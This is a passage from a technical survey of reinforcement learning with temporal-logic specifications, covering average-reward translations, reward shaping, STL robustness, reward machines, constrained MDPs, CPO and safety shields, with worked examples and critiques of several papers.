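If the lift comes once in a million calls, the robot gets no reward for about a million steps and then 1 per step forever, so its long-run average reward is still 1.

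The average is also unaffected by the machine's incorrect rewards. Suppose the lift can crash and trap the robot but has not done so yet. The machine rewards every step until the crash and none after it, so the average is 0, as it should be. If a robot repeats an action in some state forever, every possible outcome eventually appears with probability 1. Errors about the component where a run settles therefore last only a finite time.

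### What the translation guarantees

Write $R(\pi)$ for the expected average reward of a policy and $\mathrm{Sat}(\pi)$ for its satisfaction probability. Le and colleagues prove two things:

- Every policy $\pi$ has $R(\pi)\le \mathrm{Sat}(\pi)$.
- For every policy $\pi$ there is a policy $\pi'$ with $\mathrm{Sat}(\pi)\le R(\pi')$. It follows $\pi$ until the run enters a true minimal component, and then takes only permitted actions.

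The best achievable value $v^*$ is therefore the same for both, and a policy with $R(\pi)\ge v^*-\varepsilon$ also has $\mathrm{Sat}(\pi)\ge v^*-\varepsilon$. The translation guarantees this without any parameter that depends on the transition probabilities. No translation to discounted rewards can do so, even with a wrapper. This guarantee does not contradict the PAC impossibility result, because limit-average rewards have no PAC algorithm either.

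Some satisfying policies score 0. If the robot uses the lift, rests twice and then calls forever, it satisfies the formula, but the flag goes down at the second rest and no new transition raises it. This is consistent with the theorem because other policies get the full score. However, a learner that explores by trying random actions can lose all later rewards in a run because of one experiment, so it will need frequent restarts.

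The machine can also become enormous. If $m$ is the number of transitions that the product could conceivably have, the machine has up to

$$2\,|Q|\cdot 2^{m}$$

states, where $|Q|$ is the number of automaton states. In the lift example, the dock has three actions and the three other cells have one each. Any of these six could conceivably lead to any of the four cells, so $m=24$ and the limit is about 34 million states. Only eight transitions are really possible, which leaves at most 512 states that can occur. On a five-by-five grid with four actions and a three-state automaton, $m$ is 7,500 and the limit is a number with more than 2,200 digits. Even if each action had only three possible outcomes, about $10^{271}$ states would remain.

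A wrapper can store $E$ as a list instead of building all these states, but a tabular learner needs separate entries for every version of $E$ it encounters. If the designer knows the possible transitions, the machine has only one more state than the automaton. In that case, Le and colleagues also give a version that can be constructed in polynomial time.

### Learning in the limit

The translation needs an algorithm that can maximize the limit-average reward. Le and colleagues build one from any PAC algorithm for discounted rewards. In round $k$, they run the PAC algorithm with discount factor $\gamma_k=1-1/k$, tolerance $\varepsilon_k=1/k$ and failure probability $\delta_k=1/k^2$, and output the resulting policy.

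To see why this works, let $w^*$ be the best average reward and $\Delta$ the gap between it and the next-best average of any deterministic positional policy. For each such policy, $1-\gamma$ times its discounted value approaches its average reward as $\gamma$ approaches 1. There are finitely many of them, so from some round on, the two numbers differ by less than $\Delta/4$ for all of them. Once the tolerance is also below $\Delta/4$, a successful round returns a policy whose average reward is more than

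$$w^*-\frac{\Delta}{4}-\frac{\Delta}{4}-\frac{\Delta}{4}=w^*-\frac{3\Delta}{4},$$

and only an optimal policy has an average that high. The expected number of failed rounds is at most $\sum_k 1/k^2\approx1.64$, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. After some round, every policy that the algorithm outputs is exactly optimal. This settled another open question from Alur and colleagues, whether any algorithm can learn all LTL specifications in the limit.

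Nobody can tell when that round has come. In the corridor example, *rush* has the higher discounted value until about round 9,000 if the average wait is 1,000 steps, and until about round 900,000 if it is 100,000 steps. Each round also needs more samples than the last. Le and colleagues suggest reusing samples from earlier rounds, since many PAC algorithms estimate the transition probabilities anyway, but they did no experiments.

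An older idea uses R-max, an algorithm that has a PAC guarantee if it is given the time policies take to come close to their average reward. One can run R-max with larger and larger guesses for this time. For any fixed tolerance, this method yields nearly optimal policies in the limit, but it is unclear how to reach exact optimality, because the time needed grows as the tolerance shrinks.

### Environments with several separate parts

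On their slides for the paper, Le and colleagues name R-learning, RVI Q-learning and Differential Q-learning as candidates for use with the translation, and ask whether they converge without assumptions on the MDP. Their known guarantees require an environment in which the best average reward is the same from every starting state. Differential Q-learning shows why. It replaces discounting with a running estimate $\bar r$ of the best average reward. After a step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, it computes

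$$d = r-\bar r+\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a),$$

then adds $\alpha d$ to $Q(s,a)$ and $\eta\alpha d$ to $\bar r$, where $\alpha$ and $\eta$ are small positive numbers.

Suppose the robot has gambled and is now stuck at either the charger or the dead end, where it has only one action. Each step gives $d=1-\bar r$ at the charger and $d=-\bar r$ in the dead end. No single value of $\bar r$ makes both zero. Without restarts, the learner would see only one of these cells, but if it keeps visiting both over many episodes, its estimates can never settle in both.

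An MDP is multichain if runs of a single policy can settle in separate parts of it, as runs of *gamble* do here. *Faster Fixed-Point Methods for Multichain MDPs* (2025) explains that the best average in such an MDP may depend on the starting state, and that a single Bellman equation is no longer enough. The machine of Le and colleagues usually produces a multichain MDP even if the environment has only one part, because $E$ never shrinks, and once it grows a run cannot return to an earlier version of it.

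The three algorithms on the slides can run on the translated problem, but their convergence proofs don't apply. The sequence of discounted problems does have a proof. Research on other multichain algorithms is recent. According to *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (2026), model-based and value-based methods already existed for this setting, but policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, had no convergence guarantee. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (October 2026) proposes learning algorithms that decompose the MDP into a hierarchy, and notes that the learner may need several runs to see all the relevant parts.

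### Learning in a single unending run

Restricting the problem also lets ordinary average-reward algorithms work. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Translating Omega-Regular Specifications to Average Objectives for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the environment is communicating, meaning every state is reachable from every other. They also assume that the specification is an absolute liveness property, meaning that adding any finite beginning to a satisfying run gives another satisfying run. $\mathsf{GF}\,\mathit{charge}$ and $\mathsf{FG}\,\mathit{charge}$ have this property. The full patrol formula does not, because a single visit to the danger zone violates it permanently. Putting "eventually" in front of the formula gives it this property, but also allows the robot to enter the danger zone any finite number of times.

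Under these assumptions, the simple reward of 1 per accepting transition is usable again. It failed in the patrol example because half of the gambles ended in a dead end, but a communicating environment has no dead ends. The highest satisfaction probability is therefore either 0 or 1, so there is no longer a trade-off between frequent success and certain success.

The automaton can still create dead ends. For $\mathsf{FG}\,a\vee\mathsf{FG}\,\neg a$, it has to commit to one half of the formula and cannot switch later. Kazemi and colleagues add an action, with reward $c<0$, that resets the automaton to its starting state without changing the environment's state. This makes the product communicating. A finite number of resets doesn't affect whether the run satisfies the specification, because the specification doesn't depend on how the run began.

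The penalty $c$ must be large enough to stop the learner from resetting forever. Suppose the specification is "eventually always in the sun, or infinitely often at the charger". A sunny cell loses the sun about once in 1,000 steps, and elsewhere the robot can charge every ten steps. If the robot stays in the sunny cell and resets the automaton after each cloud, it averages a reward of about $(1000+c)/1000$ per step while violating the specification. Charging averages 0.1, so $c$ must be below about −900 for charging to rank higher. In general, Kazemi and colleagues require $c<-1/p_{\min}$, where $p_{\min}$ is a lower bound on how often a positional policy resets in the long run if it never stops resetting. This bound depends on the unknown transition probabilities, so the method has the same weakness as those with a goal state or two discount factors.

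The guarantee also covers only positional policies on the product. For $\mathsf{FG}\,a$, a policy that sees $a$ once, resets, sees it twice, resets, and so on violates the formula, but it has the same average reward as one that sees $a$ forever because its resets become increasingly rare. This hardly matters in practice, because Differential Q-learning only produces positional policies.

That algorithm's convergence also requires the solution of the Bellman equation to be unique up to a constant. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* notes that this can fail even in communicating MDPs. Suppose a robot can stay at either of two chargers for a reward of 1 per step, or move between them in one unrewarded step. Any two values for the chargers that differ by at most 1 then solve the equation. The reset action does not rule this out. However, Kazemi and colleagues cite other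 algorithms that are guaranteed to find an optimal policy from a single run in a wider class of environments, which may also contain states that every policy eventually leaves for good. For this class, they extend the translation to specifications where adding or removing the beginning of a run does not change whether the run satisfies them.

The experiments date from 2022, and the later journal version reprints them. Without restarts, the two-discount scheme and the goal-state reduction both failed on many of the ten models, whatever their settings. On every model, the average-reward method found a policy with satisfaction probability 1 for at least one combination of settings. The table shows training times in seconds for six models after tuning by hand, with restarts allowed for the two older methods.

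| Model | Product states | Penalty $c$ | Average reward, no restarts | Goal state, restarts | Two discounts, restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small frozen lake | 64 | −1 | 0.99 | 20.23 | 9.88 |
| Five-by-five grid | 100 | −1 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 1.02 |
| Large frozen lake | 256 | −1 | 4.07 | 3.88 | 8.79 |
| "Adverse" | 507 | −150 | 8.51 | 7.09 | 12.56 |
| Double grid | 5,183 | −2 | 16.43 | 3.45 | 3.09 |
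| Busy ring | 15,426 | −1 | 6.08 | 3.94 | 2.33 |

The average-reward method was slowest on the two largest products. A penalty of −1 was enough on eight of the ten models, but "Adverse" needed a much larger one. Kazemi and colleagues found that penalty with the help of a model checker, which a user cannot apply to an unknown environment.

### Earning a second reward along the way

The journal version by Kazemi and colleagues, published in March 2026, adds an ordinary average reward, also called a mean payoff. The learner must maximize this reward, but only among the policies that satisfy the specification with the highest possible probability. An exact solution may need unlimited memory. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step at its workplace and nothing at its charger, which it must visit infinitely often. If it works for $k$ steps between visits, its average is $k/(k+2)$. With $k=198$ this is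 0.99, but no fixed $k$ gives 1. To reach 1, the robot must keep lengthening its working periods while still always returning to the charger.

The translation handles this with random inspections. The learner collects the ordinary reward until an inspection begins, which happens with a small probability $\beta$ at each step. The inspection reduces every reward by a fixed amount until the learner takes an accepting transition. The learner can also end an inspection or reset the automaton for a large penalty. If $\beta$ is small enough, and the penalty is large enough for that $\beta$, the best positional policy satisfies the specification and comes within any chosen $\varepsilon$ of the highest possible average. Shrinking $\beta$ towards zero while the learned policy runs closes the remaining gap. Both thresholds again depend on the environment.

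Kazemi and colleagues tested this on seven small problems with 8 to 896 product states, again without restarts. The learned policies satisfied the specification with probability 1 in all seven. Their average rewards were within 0.004 of the optimum in six and 0.1 below it in the seventh.

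## Partial credit and graded satisfaction

A reward can rank every policy correctly and still be too sparse to learn from, meaning that the learner almost never receives it. Suppose a robot is rewarded only for visiting three rooms in a fixed order, and a robot that moves at random completes each stage in time with probability 1/100. It then completes all three stages in about one episode in a million and earns 0 in the rest.

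*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hau and Abate, 2026) compares training with and without reward shaping on a slippery grid of 100 cells, where the task is to reach three goals in order. The learner keeps a probability distribution over the possible transition probabilities, updates it after each step, and plans by simulating runs. The basic reward comes only when the automaton accepts. Shaping adds a smaller bonus when the run first reaches each intermediate automaton state. With shaping, training converged in 75 episodes, and the policy satisfied the formula in 99.8% of tests. Without shaping, average satisfaction was 5.67% after 75 episodes, and training took 175 episodes to reach a similar level. This is a single task on a small grid, and the lack of shaping should slow training more when the sequence of goals is longer.

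Hau and Abate present the bonus as a potential function, which would leave the best policies unchanged. But their algorithm stops rewarding an automaton state once the run has reached it. The state's potential then drops to zero without a matching deduction from the learner's reward, so the sum no longer telescopes and the invariance theorem doesn't apply. This does no harm here because every bonus lies on the way to the last goal, but it could do harm in a task where an early goal can lead to a dead end.

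### A language for tasks with stages

Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2020), in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, designed a specification language that makes partial credit easy to compute. Their tool, SPECTRL, compiles it into rewards. The language has four constructs:

- "achieve $b$" means that the run must reach a state where condition $b$ holds.
- "$\varphi$ ensuring $b$" means that the run must complete task $\varphi$ while $b$ holds throughout.
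- "$\varphi_1;\varphi_2$" means that the run must complete $\varphi_1$ and then $\varphi_2$.
- "$\varphi_1$ or $\varphi_2$" means that either task will do.

A drone might have to reach a point $q$, take a photograph there and return to its owner at $p$, while avoiding a building and keeping some fuel. Every task must end within a fixed number of steps, so the language can't express an endless patrol.

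Each condition also has a numerical version that is positive exactly when the condition holds. For "reach $x$", which means getting within distance 1 of $x$, it is 1 minus the distance to $x$. For "avoid the building", it is the distance to the building. SPECTRL then builds a task monitor, an automaton with registers that store real numbers. The drone's monitor has four registers: two record how close the drone was to $q$ and $p$ when it completed each stage, and the others hold the smallest distance to the building and the lowest fuel level so far. If the run ends in the monitor's final state, its reward is the smallest of the four numbers. The learner observes the registers. It also chooses when to advance the monitor, much as it chooses $\epsilon$-moves, because the drone may be near $q$ for several steps and any of them could count as its arrival.

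A run that ends anywhere else gets $-\infty$, which is as uninformative as a sparse reward. SPECTRL replaces this value with

$$\alpha_{\max}+2C_u\,(d-D)+C_\ell.$$

$\alpha_{\max}$ measures how close the run came to completing the stage in which it ended. The depth $d$ of that stage is the length of the longest path to it from the monitor's starting state, and $D$ is the greatest depth in the monitor. The user has to supply $C_u$, an upper bound on the size of $\alpha$, and $C_\ell$, a lower bound on the reward of finished runs.

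With $D=3$, $C_u=10$ and $C_\ell=0$, a run that never leaves the first stage scores between −70 and −50. A run that ends in the next stage scores between −50 and −30, and one that ends in the last unfinished stage scores between −30 and −10. Every finished run scores above 0. Progress within a stage raises a run's score, but never above that of a run that has completed more stages.

### Runs keep their order, but policies may not

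Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that if one run has a higher reward than another before shaping, it also has a higher reward afterwards. In a deterministic environment, a fixed policy always produces the same run, so the best policy stays the best. In a random environment, a policy's value is an average over many runs, and shaping can change which policy has the highest average even though it preserves the order of the runs.

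With the same numbers, suppose one policy finishes the task with probability 0.6 and a reward of 0.5, and otherwise gets stuck in the first stage with $\alpha_{\max}=-5$, for a score of −65. Its average is $0.3-26=-25.7$. Another policy always reaches the last unfinished stage but stops just short of the target, with $\alpha_{\max}=-0.1$. It scores −20.1, so the shaped reward ranks a policy that never succeeds above one that succeeds 60% of the time. The unshaped reward is no better, since any policy that can fail averages $-\infty$, whether it fails once in a million runs or every time.

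The experiments used a simulated robot that moved on a plane with random errors in its motion, and tested it on seven tasks with one to five targets each. The learning algorithm was augmented random search, which tries random changes to a policy's parameters and moves towards those that score better. The success rate came close to 100% in all five training runs on the first five tasks, and in four out of five on the two longest tasks. Without shaping, the algorithm could learn only if it happened to sample a policy that finished the task, which hurt performance most on tasks with three or more targets in sequence.

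TLTL, the whole-episode score from the HPRS comparison, has no monitor. It did about as well as SPECTRL on some of the shorter tasks but poorly on the long ones. At a point that the robot passes twice, the right move depends on which targets it has already visited, and TLTL's policy had no way to track them. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the monitor's effect, because SPECTRL also trained a separate neural network for each monitor state. SPECTRL's shaped reward still arrives only at the end of a run. That suits random search, which compares whole runs, but an algorithm that learns step by step has to work out which actions led to the reward.

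### Measuring the margin

Signal temporal logic (STL) extends numerical scoring to a general logic for measured quantities in real time. Its basic statements are inequalities such as $\mu(s)\ge 0$, and its temporal operators have time limits. For example, $\mathsf{G}_{[0,1000]}\,\mathsf{F}_{[0,100]}\,\mathit{near}$ requires that, at every time up to 1,000, the robot will be near its charger at some point within the next 100 time units.

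The robustness score $\rho$ measures by how much a run meets such a formula. For an inequality it is simply $\mu(s)$, and the other rules are

$$\rho(\neg\varphi)=-\rho(\varphi),\qquad \rho(\varphi_1\wedge\varphi_2)=\min\{\rho(\varphi_1),\rho(\varphi_2)\},$$
$$\rho(\mathsf{F}_{[a,b]}\varphi)=\max_{t\in[a,b]}\rho(\varphi,t),\qquad \rho(\mathsf{G}_{[a,b]}\varphi)=\min_{t\in[a,b]}\rho(\varphi,t).$$

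A run with a positive score satisfies the formula, and a run with a negative score violates it. If "near" means within one metre, then $\mu$ is 1 minus the distance in metres. A robot scores 0.2 if it always gets within 0.8 metres in time but gets no closer than that in its worst stretch. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* (Jones, Aksaray and colleagues, 2015) compares two paths that both visit the required regions. One passes through the middle of each region and scores 0.3, while the other only clips a corner of one region and scores 0.05.

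The score helps an engineer who worries about noisy sensors, but a learner that maximises it can choose the wrong policy. Suppose the robot must get within one metre of its charger once before a deadline. An old dock always stops it 0.9 metres away. A new dock brings it all the way to the charger with probability 0.6, and otherwise jams and leaves it 1.2 metres away.

| Dock | Score of each run | Expected score | Satisfaction probability |
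|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.1 | 0.10 | 1 |
| New | 1 or −0.2 | 0.52 | 0.6 |

A learner that maximises the expected score chooses the new dock, and would do so even if that dock worked only 26% of the time. A wide margin in some runs outweighs failure in others, as frequent charging did in the patrol example.

Jones and colleagues claim that under certain conditions the policy with the best expected score also has the best satisfaction probability. Their proof covers formulas of the form "eventually $\psi$". It divides space into regions and assumes that scores tend to be higher in regions closer to the satisfying ones, or deeper inside them. The two docks can meet these conditions, since the middle of the charging area scores higher than its rim, and the rim higher than the floor outside. They are therefore a counterexample, and the claim is false in general. The proof assumes that the satisfaction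 probability can rise while the margins stay fixed, but switching docks changes both.

Their experiments show why people use the score anyway. In one task, a robot had to enter a blue region and a green one every four time units. After 1,200 episodes, the policy trained on robustness scores satisfied the formula in all 500 trials, while the policy trained on a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure satisfied it in none. The 0-or-1 reward was in theory the right one for that goal, but almost no early run succeeded, and a run that nearly alternated between the colours got the same 0 as one that went nowhere. With robustness scores, the near miss scored higher, so the learner could improve on it.

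### A graded reward at every step

A robustness score for a whole run is still only available when the run ends. In *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, Adalat and Belardinelli (2025) build monitors that give a graded reward after every step. Their labelling function assigns each proposition a number between 0 and 1 instead of true or false. For a pole balanced on a cart, "balanced" is 1 when the pole is upright and falls to 0 as its angle reaches 0.209 radians. Negation, "and" and "or" work as in discounted LTL, while "eventually" takes the largest value so far and "always" the smallest. Registers store these running values, and the reward at each step is the current value of the formula times a weight. If the run violates a safety formula, the monitor gives a fixed reward of zero or less from then on.

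Because the learner adds up these rewards, early progress can earn more than completing the task. Suppose an episode has 100 steps and the formula is "eventually at the goal". A robot that goes straight to a spot with value 0.8 and stays there earns 80. Another robot takes a detour on which the value stays at 0, reaches the goal after 30 steps, and earns only 70, although it completes the task and the first robot does not.

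In this construction, the learner observes the monitor's state but not its registers, even though the reward depends on them. The same observed state can therefore yield different rewards, depending on what happened earlier in the run. SPECTRL avoids this problem by showing the learner the registers.

Adalat and Belardinelli compared graded monitors with true-or-false monitors and with each environment's handwritten reward. They used Q-learning on grid worlds and, on continuous tasks, proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common method for training neural-network policies. The table shows task completion for six of the twelve environments, averaged over training.

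| Environment | Handwritten reward | True-or-false monitor | Graded monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
| Pendulum | 74.4% | 45.0% | 72.1% |
| Mountain Car | 39.8% | 37.0% | 42.3% |
| Taxi | 71.2% | 46.5% | 52.8% |
| Frozen Lake | 58.9% | 62.2% | 59.0% |
| Conveyor Belt | 61.0% | 27.1% | 28.7% |

The graded monitor beat the true-or-false one in eleven environments, all except Frozen Lake, though often by only a percentage point or two. It beat the handwritten reward in three. Adalat and Belardinelli note that on grids, distance to the goal ignores obstacles, so it can lead the learner into the wrong area. The measure of success, task completion, also somewhat favours graded rewards because it is itself graded. For the pole on a cart, it is the average of the same two numbers used to build the graded reward. The results are therefore little guide to how often the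 policies satisfied the formulas in the ordinary true-or-false sense.

### Reward machines with clocks

For formulas with time limits, a monitor also has to track when events happened. If a robot must return to base within 30 steps of every visit to a target, each visit starts a new deadline, and several may be running at once. Earlier methods gave the learner a window of past states, but the number of possible histories quickly becomes too large. With 20 regions and a window of ten steps, there are up to $20^{10}$, or about ten trillion.

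In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) store the deadlines instead. They translate the formula into an automaton with a clock. When the formula contains an "and", the automaton splits into one copy for each part, and every copy must accept. The reward machine keeps a list of clock readings and, for each reading, the weight on every automaton state. The weights add up to 1. The reward at each step is a constant $r$ times the total weight on accepting states, and the discounting follows the two-discount scheme.

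The method uses imaginary noise to account for how narrowly a condition is met or missed. In one example, a robot must eventually stay within distance 1 of position 4, and whenever it leaves this zone it must return within one time unit. At position 3.1, the robot is inside by only 0.1, so the machine treats it as inside with weight 0.6 and outside with weight 0.4. Half of the 0.4 goes to a new copy, which starts its clock at zero and tracks the robot's return. The other half stays in the accepting state to detect later departures. The accepting weight is now 0.8, so with $r=0.1$ the reward drops from 0.1 to 0.08, even though the robot hasn't violated the specification.

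Bozkurt and colleagues choose not to maximise expected robustness, because a few runs with high scores could make up for frequent violations. They prove that a policy whose expected return is 1, the maximum, satisfies the formula with probability 1. That return requires the full reward at every step from the beginning. In all of their experiments, the robot must first travel to a target, so it can't achieve this return and the guarantee doesn't cover those tasks.

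Splitting the weight creates a new kind of partial credit for policies that earn less than the maximum return. Suppose the formula requires the robot to visit both a workshop and a store. A policy that always visits the workshop soon but never visits the store gets about half the maximum return, since one of the two copies accepts. A policy that visits both with probability 0.4, and otherwise visits neither, gets at most 0.4 of the maximum. The first policy ranks higher, although it never satisfies the formula.

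Bozkurt and colleagues tested the method by training policies with PPO in five simulated environments, from a cart with a pole to a robotic hand. In each, a horizontal position had to pass 3, later pass −3, and never leave the range from −6 to 6. They compared the method with learners that received robustness scores as rewards and had either a window of 5, 50 or 500 past observations or a network with its own memory. Policies trained with the new machine quickly reached a satisfaction rate of 1 and beat the other learners in every environment except one, where the other learners were competitive. When the task also required a return to the middle within 30 steps of each visit to a target, the other learners did much worse, while the machine's policies remained optimal or nearly optimal.

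A version of the machine without the imaginary noise had almost the same satisfaction rates but usually lower robustness scores. So the memory and the automaton-based rewards accounted for most of the success, and the grading mainly increased robustness. However, the memory's list held at most 50 clock readings, and any weight beyond that counted as failure.

Another approach does the logical work before learning starts. Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, use a tube, a region that moves and changes size over time such that any run inside it satisfies the formula. For a tube with centre $c(t)$ and radius $r(t)$, the reward at time $t$ is

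$$k\,\big(r(t)-\lVert x_t-c(t)\rVert\big),$$

which is positive inside the tube and negative outside. The learner needs to know the time but nothing about the past. Staying inside is sufficient for satisfaction, but the sum of these rewards doesn't enforce it. A run that leaves the tube briefly and otherwise follows its centre can earn more than one that stays just inside the edge throughout. Someone also has to construct a tube that the robot is able to follow.

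### Learning from each step several times

Counterfactual experience makes learning faster without giving any partial credit. *Reward Machines* (2020) illustrates this with a robot that must fetch coffee and take it to an office. If the robot enters the office without coffee, an ordinary learner finds out only that this earns nothing. A program with access to the reward machine can also compute what the same step would have earned if the robot had been carrying coffee.

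*Reward Machines* (2020) turns this into a general method. After a step from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$, the program goes through every machine state $\bar u$, looks up the next machine state $\bar u'$ and the reward $\bar r$, and gives the learner the experience

$$\big((s,\bar u),\;a,\;\bar r,\;(s',\bar u')\big).$$

A machine with ten states yields ten experiences per step. All ten are valid samples from the product of the environment and the machine, because the environment moves from $s$ to $s'$ with the same probability whatever state the machine is in. Q-learning's convergence guarantee therefore still holds with these extra updates. The ranking of policies also stays the same, because the rewards don't change.

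In the task with three rooms, the robot no longer has to complete the whole sequence by luck. Any visit to the third room produces a reward in the machine state where the first two visits are already done. If the robot visits that room in one episode out of a hundred, the learner gets its first useful reward after about a hundred episodes instead of a million. It can then use what it has learned about the third room to learn from later visits to the second. The fastest learners in the frozen-lake comparison of the two-discount scheme used this method.

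The method suits only off-policy algorithms, which can learn about one policy from actions that another policy chose. Q-learning, for example, needs a correctly sampled next state and updates using the best action from there, so it doesn't matter why the robot took action $a$. Deep Q-networks can use the extra experiences easily because they already learn from a store of past steps. An on-policy algorithm such as PPO evaluates its current policy using runs produced by that policy. The robot entered the office while following its policy for "no coffee", and its policy for "has coffee" might have chosen a different action. If PPO treated the invented experience as part of a real run, it would learn from a mixture of situations and actions that its policy doesn't produce.

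The machine must also have a manageable number of states. The program can't try every possible value of SPECTRL's registers or every list of clock readings, though it could try a selection. The learner must also observe the environment fully. *Learning Reward Machines* (2021) points out that with partial observations, a step may be possible in one machine state and impossible in another. Suppose a robot can't see whether a distant door is open, and the machine's state tracks whether the robot has pressed the button that opens it. The robot can step through the doorway only after pressing the button, but the method would also record that step for the machine state in which the robot hasn't pressed the button. The learner would then overestimate its chances of getting through a closed door.

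## A single penalty compared with constrained optimisation and shields

Most of the methods so far put the whole requirement into one reward. Safety engineers often prefer two separate numbers: a reward for doing the task and a cost for causing harm. A constrained MDP is an ordinary MDP with a cost function and a limit $d$. The learner has to solve

$$\max_\pi J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d,$$

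where $J(\pi)$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards under policy $\pi$ and $J_C(\pi)$ the expected discounted sum of costs. There can be several costs, each with its own limit. If entering a terminal danger zone costs 1 and nothing else costs anything, then without discounting $J_C(\pi)$ is the probability of ever entering it.

A limit on expected cost only weakly constrains any single run. With $d=0.1$, a policy may incur a cost of 10 in one run out of a hundred, as long as the other 99 have zero cost. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list stricter constraints that cap the probability that a run ever enters an unsafe state, require the total cost to stay under the limit with probability 1, or limit the cost at every step.

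### Lagrange multipliers

Lagrangian methods give the learner the reward $r-\lambda c$, where $c$ is the cost of the step and $\lambda\ge 0$, the multiplier, is its price. They adjust the price during training. In the form that Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe, the update is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda+\alpha\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\big),$$

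so the price rises while the current policy exceeds the limit and falls when there is room to spare.

This requires no knowledge of the transition probabilities, and any algorithm can maximise $r-\lambda c$ for a fixed $\lambda$. But the training program must keep estimating the current policy's cost, and the reward changes during training, so convergence proofs for a fixed reward no longer apply. The method also does not protect the robot during training. The multiplier usually starts at zero, so the cost has no effect on the first policies, and the multiplier rises only after the learner has broken the limit. Later the multiplier tends to overshoot, and the cost swings around the limit. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats these swings as a control problem and reduces them with a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for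 them, so far only in simulation.

### Constrained policy optimisation

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) instead builds the limit into each update. Its method, CPO, extends trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which improves a neural-network policy in steps of limited size. At each step, CPO uses runs of the current policy to estimate the reward and cost of policies close to it. Among those whose estimated cost is within the limit, it looks for the one with the highest estimated reward. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that these estimates have the right value and slope at the current policy but can be wrong further away.

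The new policy can therefore break the limit, but only by so much:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\ \le\ d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the size of the trust region, and $\epsilon$ measures how much the new policy's choice of action in any one state changes the expected cost. With $\delta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the extra term is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon$. If a step costs at most 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100, so the bound holds trivially for every policy once $\epsilon$ exceeds about 0.07.

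CPO is designed to keep the agent safe throughout training, unlike the Lagrangian methods. However, its guarantee is loose, and the practical algorithm only approximates the update in the theorem. CPO also replaces the learner's update rule, so it does not work with every reinforcement learning algorithm.

### Shields

A shield checks each action before it reaches the environment. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes pre-shields, which remove unsafe actions before the learner chooses, from post-shields, which replace an unsafe choice with a safe one. Building either kind requires a safety formula and a model of everything in the environment that affects safety. From these, an algorithm constructs a game between the learner and the environment. It finds the states from which the learner can avoid a violation forever, whatever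 the environment does, and permits exactly the actions that keep the learner in those states.

A wrapper can do all this without changing the learner's update rule. If the model is right, safety holds from the first step of training for as long as the shield stays in place. The model must list the possible transitions, though not their probabilities, but a learner is useful largely because nobody has such a list.

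In many environments every action carries some risk, so a strict shield would block everything the robot could do. Probabilistic shields block an action only if its chance of staying safe is below a threshold, so they also require the probabilities of each action's outcomes. Könighofer and colleagues describe an application to 31 Atari games with 43 safety properties, where the shields checked safety only a limited number of steps ahead.

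A shield also can't enforce $\mathsf{GF}\,\mathit{charge}$, because no single action ever violates it. Once the requirement has a deadline, there is something to block. Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, published in March, built a shield for the time-limited formulas of signal temporal logic. For a robot that must reach a moving charger within time $\tau$, the shield computes the margin

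$$b=\tau-\frac{\text{distance}+v\,\tau}{u_{\max}-d_{\max}},$$

where $v$ is the charger's top speed, $u_{\max}$ the robot's, and $d_{\max}$ the strongest disturbance. Suppose the charger is 30 metres away and moves at up to 0.5 metres per second, while the robot can do 2 and the disturbance is at most 0.5. The margin reaches zero when 30 seconds remain. At every step the shield adds the smallest correction to the learner's action that keeps the margin from running out.

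In the first test, the robot had to visit one of two moving chargers in every window of 90 steps, and it satisfied the formula in 99.56% of training episodes. The second test added timed stays at two randomly moving targets, and the rate was 95.2%. Robots trained with the shield earned less task reward than an unconstrained robot because they had to keep leaving the rewarding area.

Most of the failures were late arrivals. Yüksel and colleagues prove a bound on the delay, but the bound depends on how far the shield had to relax its condition, so one can't calculate it beforehand. They call the method model-free, yet it assumes the robot moves at the commanded velocity apart from a bounded disturbance. They also say it works with any learning algorithm, but they tested it only with soft actor-critic, which is off-policy. The program stores the corrected action as if the learner had chosen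 it, which would be a problem for an on-policy method such as PPO.

### How large a penalty is large enough?

Constrained optimisation and shields might be unnecessary if one could simply choose a big enough penalty. Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that nobody can work out which penalty will produce a desired level of safety, and that even the right penalty does nothing for safety during training. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) try to answer the first objection with a formula in *ROSARL*.

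They consider undiscounted episodes that end in a safe or an unsafe terminal state. Ordinary rewards lie between $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$. The diameter $D$ is the longest expected time to the end of an episode, over all states and all policies that do eventually end it. The controllability $C$ is the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the probability of ending safely. (As printed, the definition gives $C=0$ whenever two policies are equally safe, for instance two harmless routes to the goal. One should count only policies that differ in safety.)

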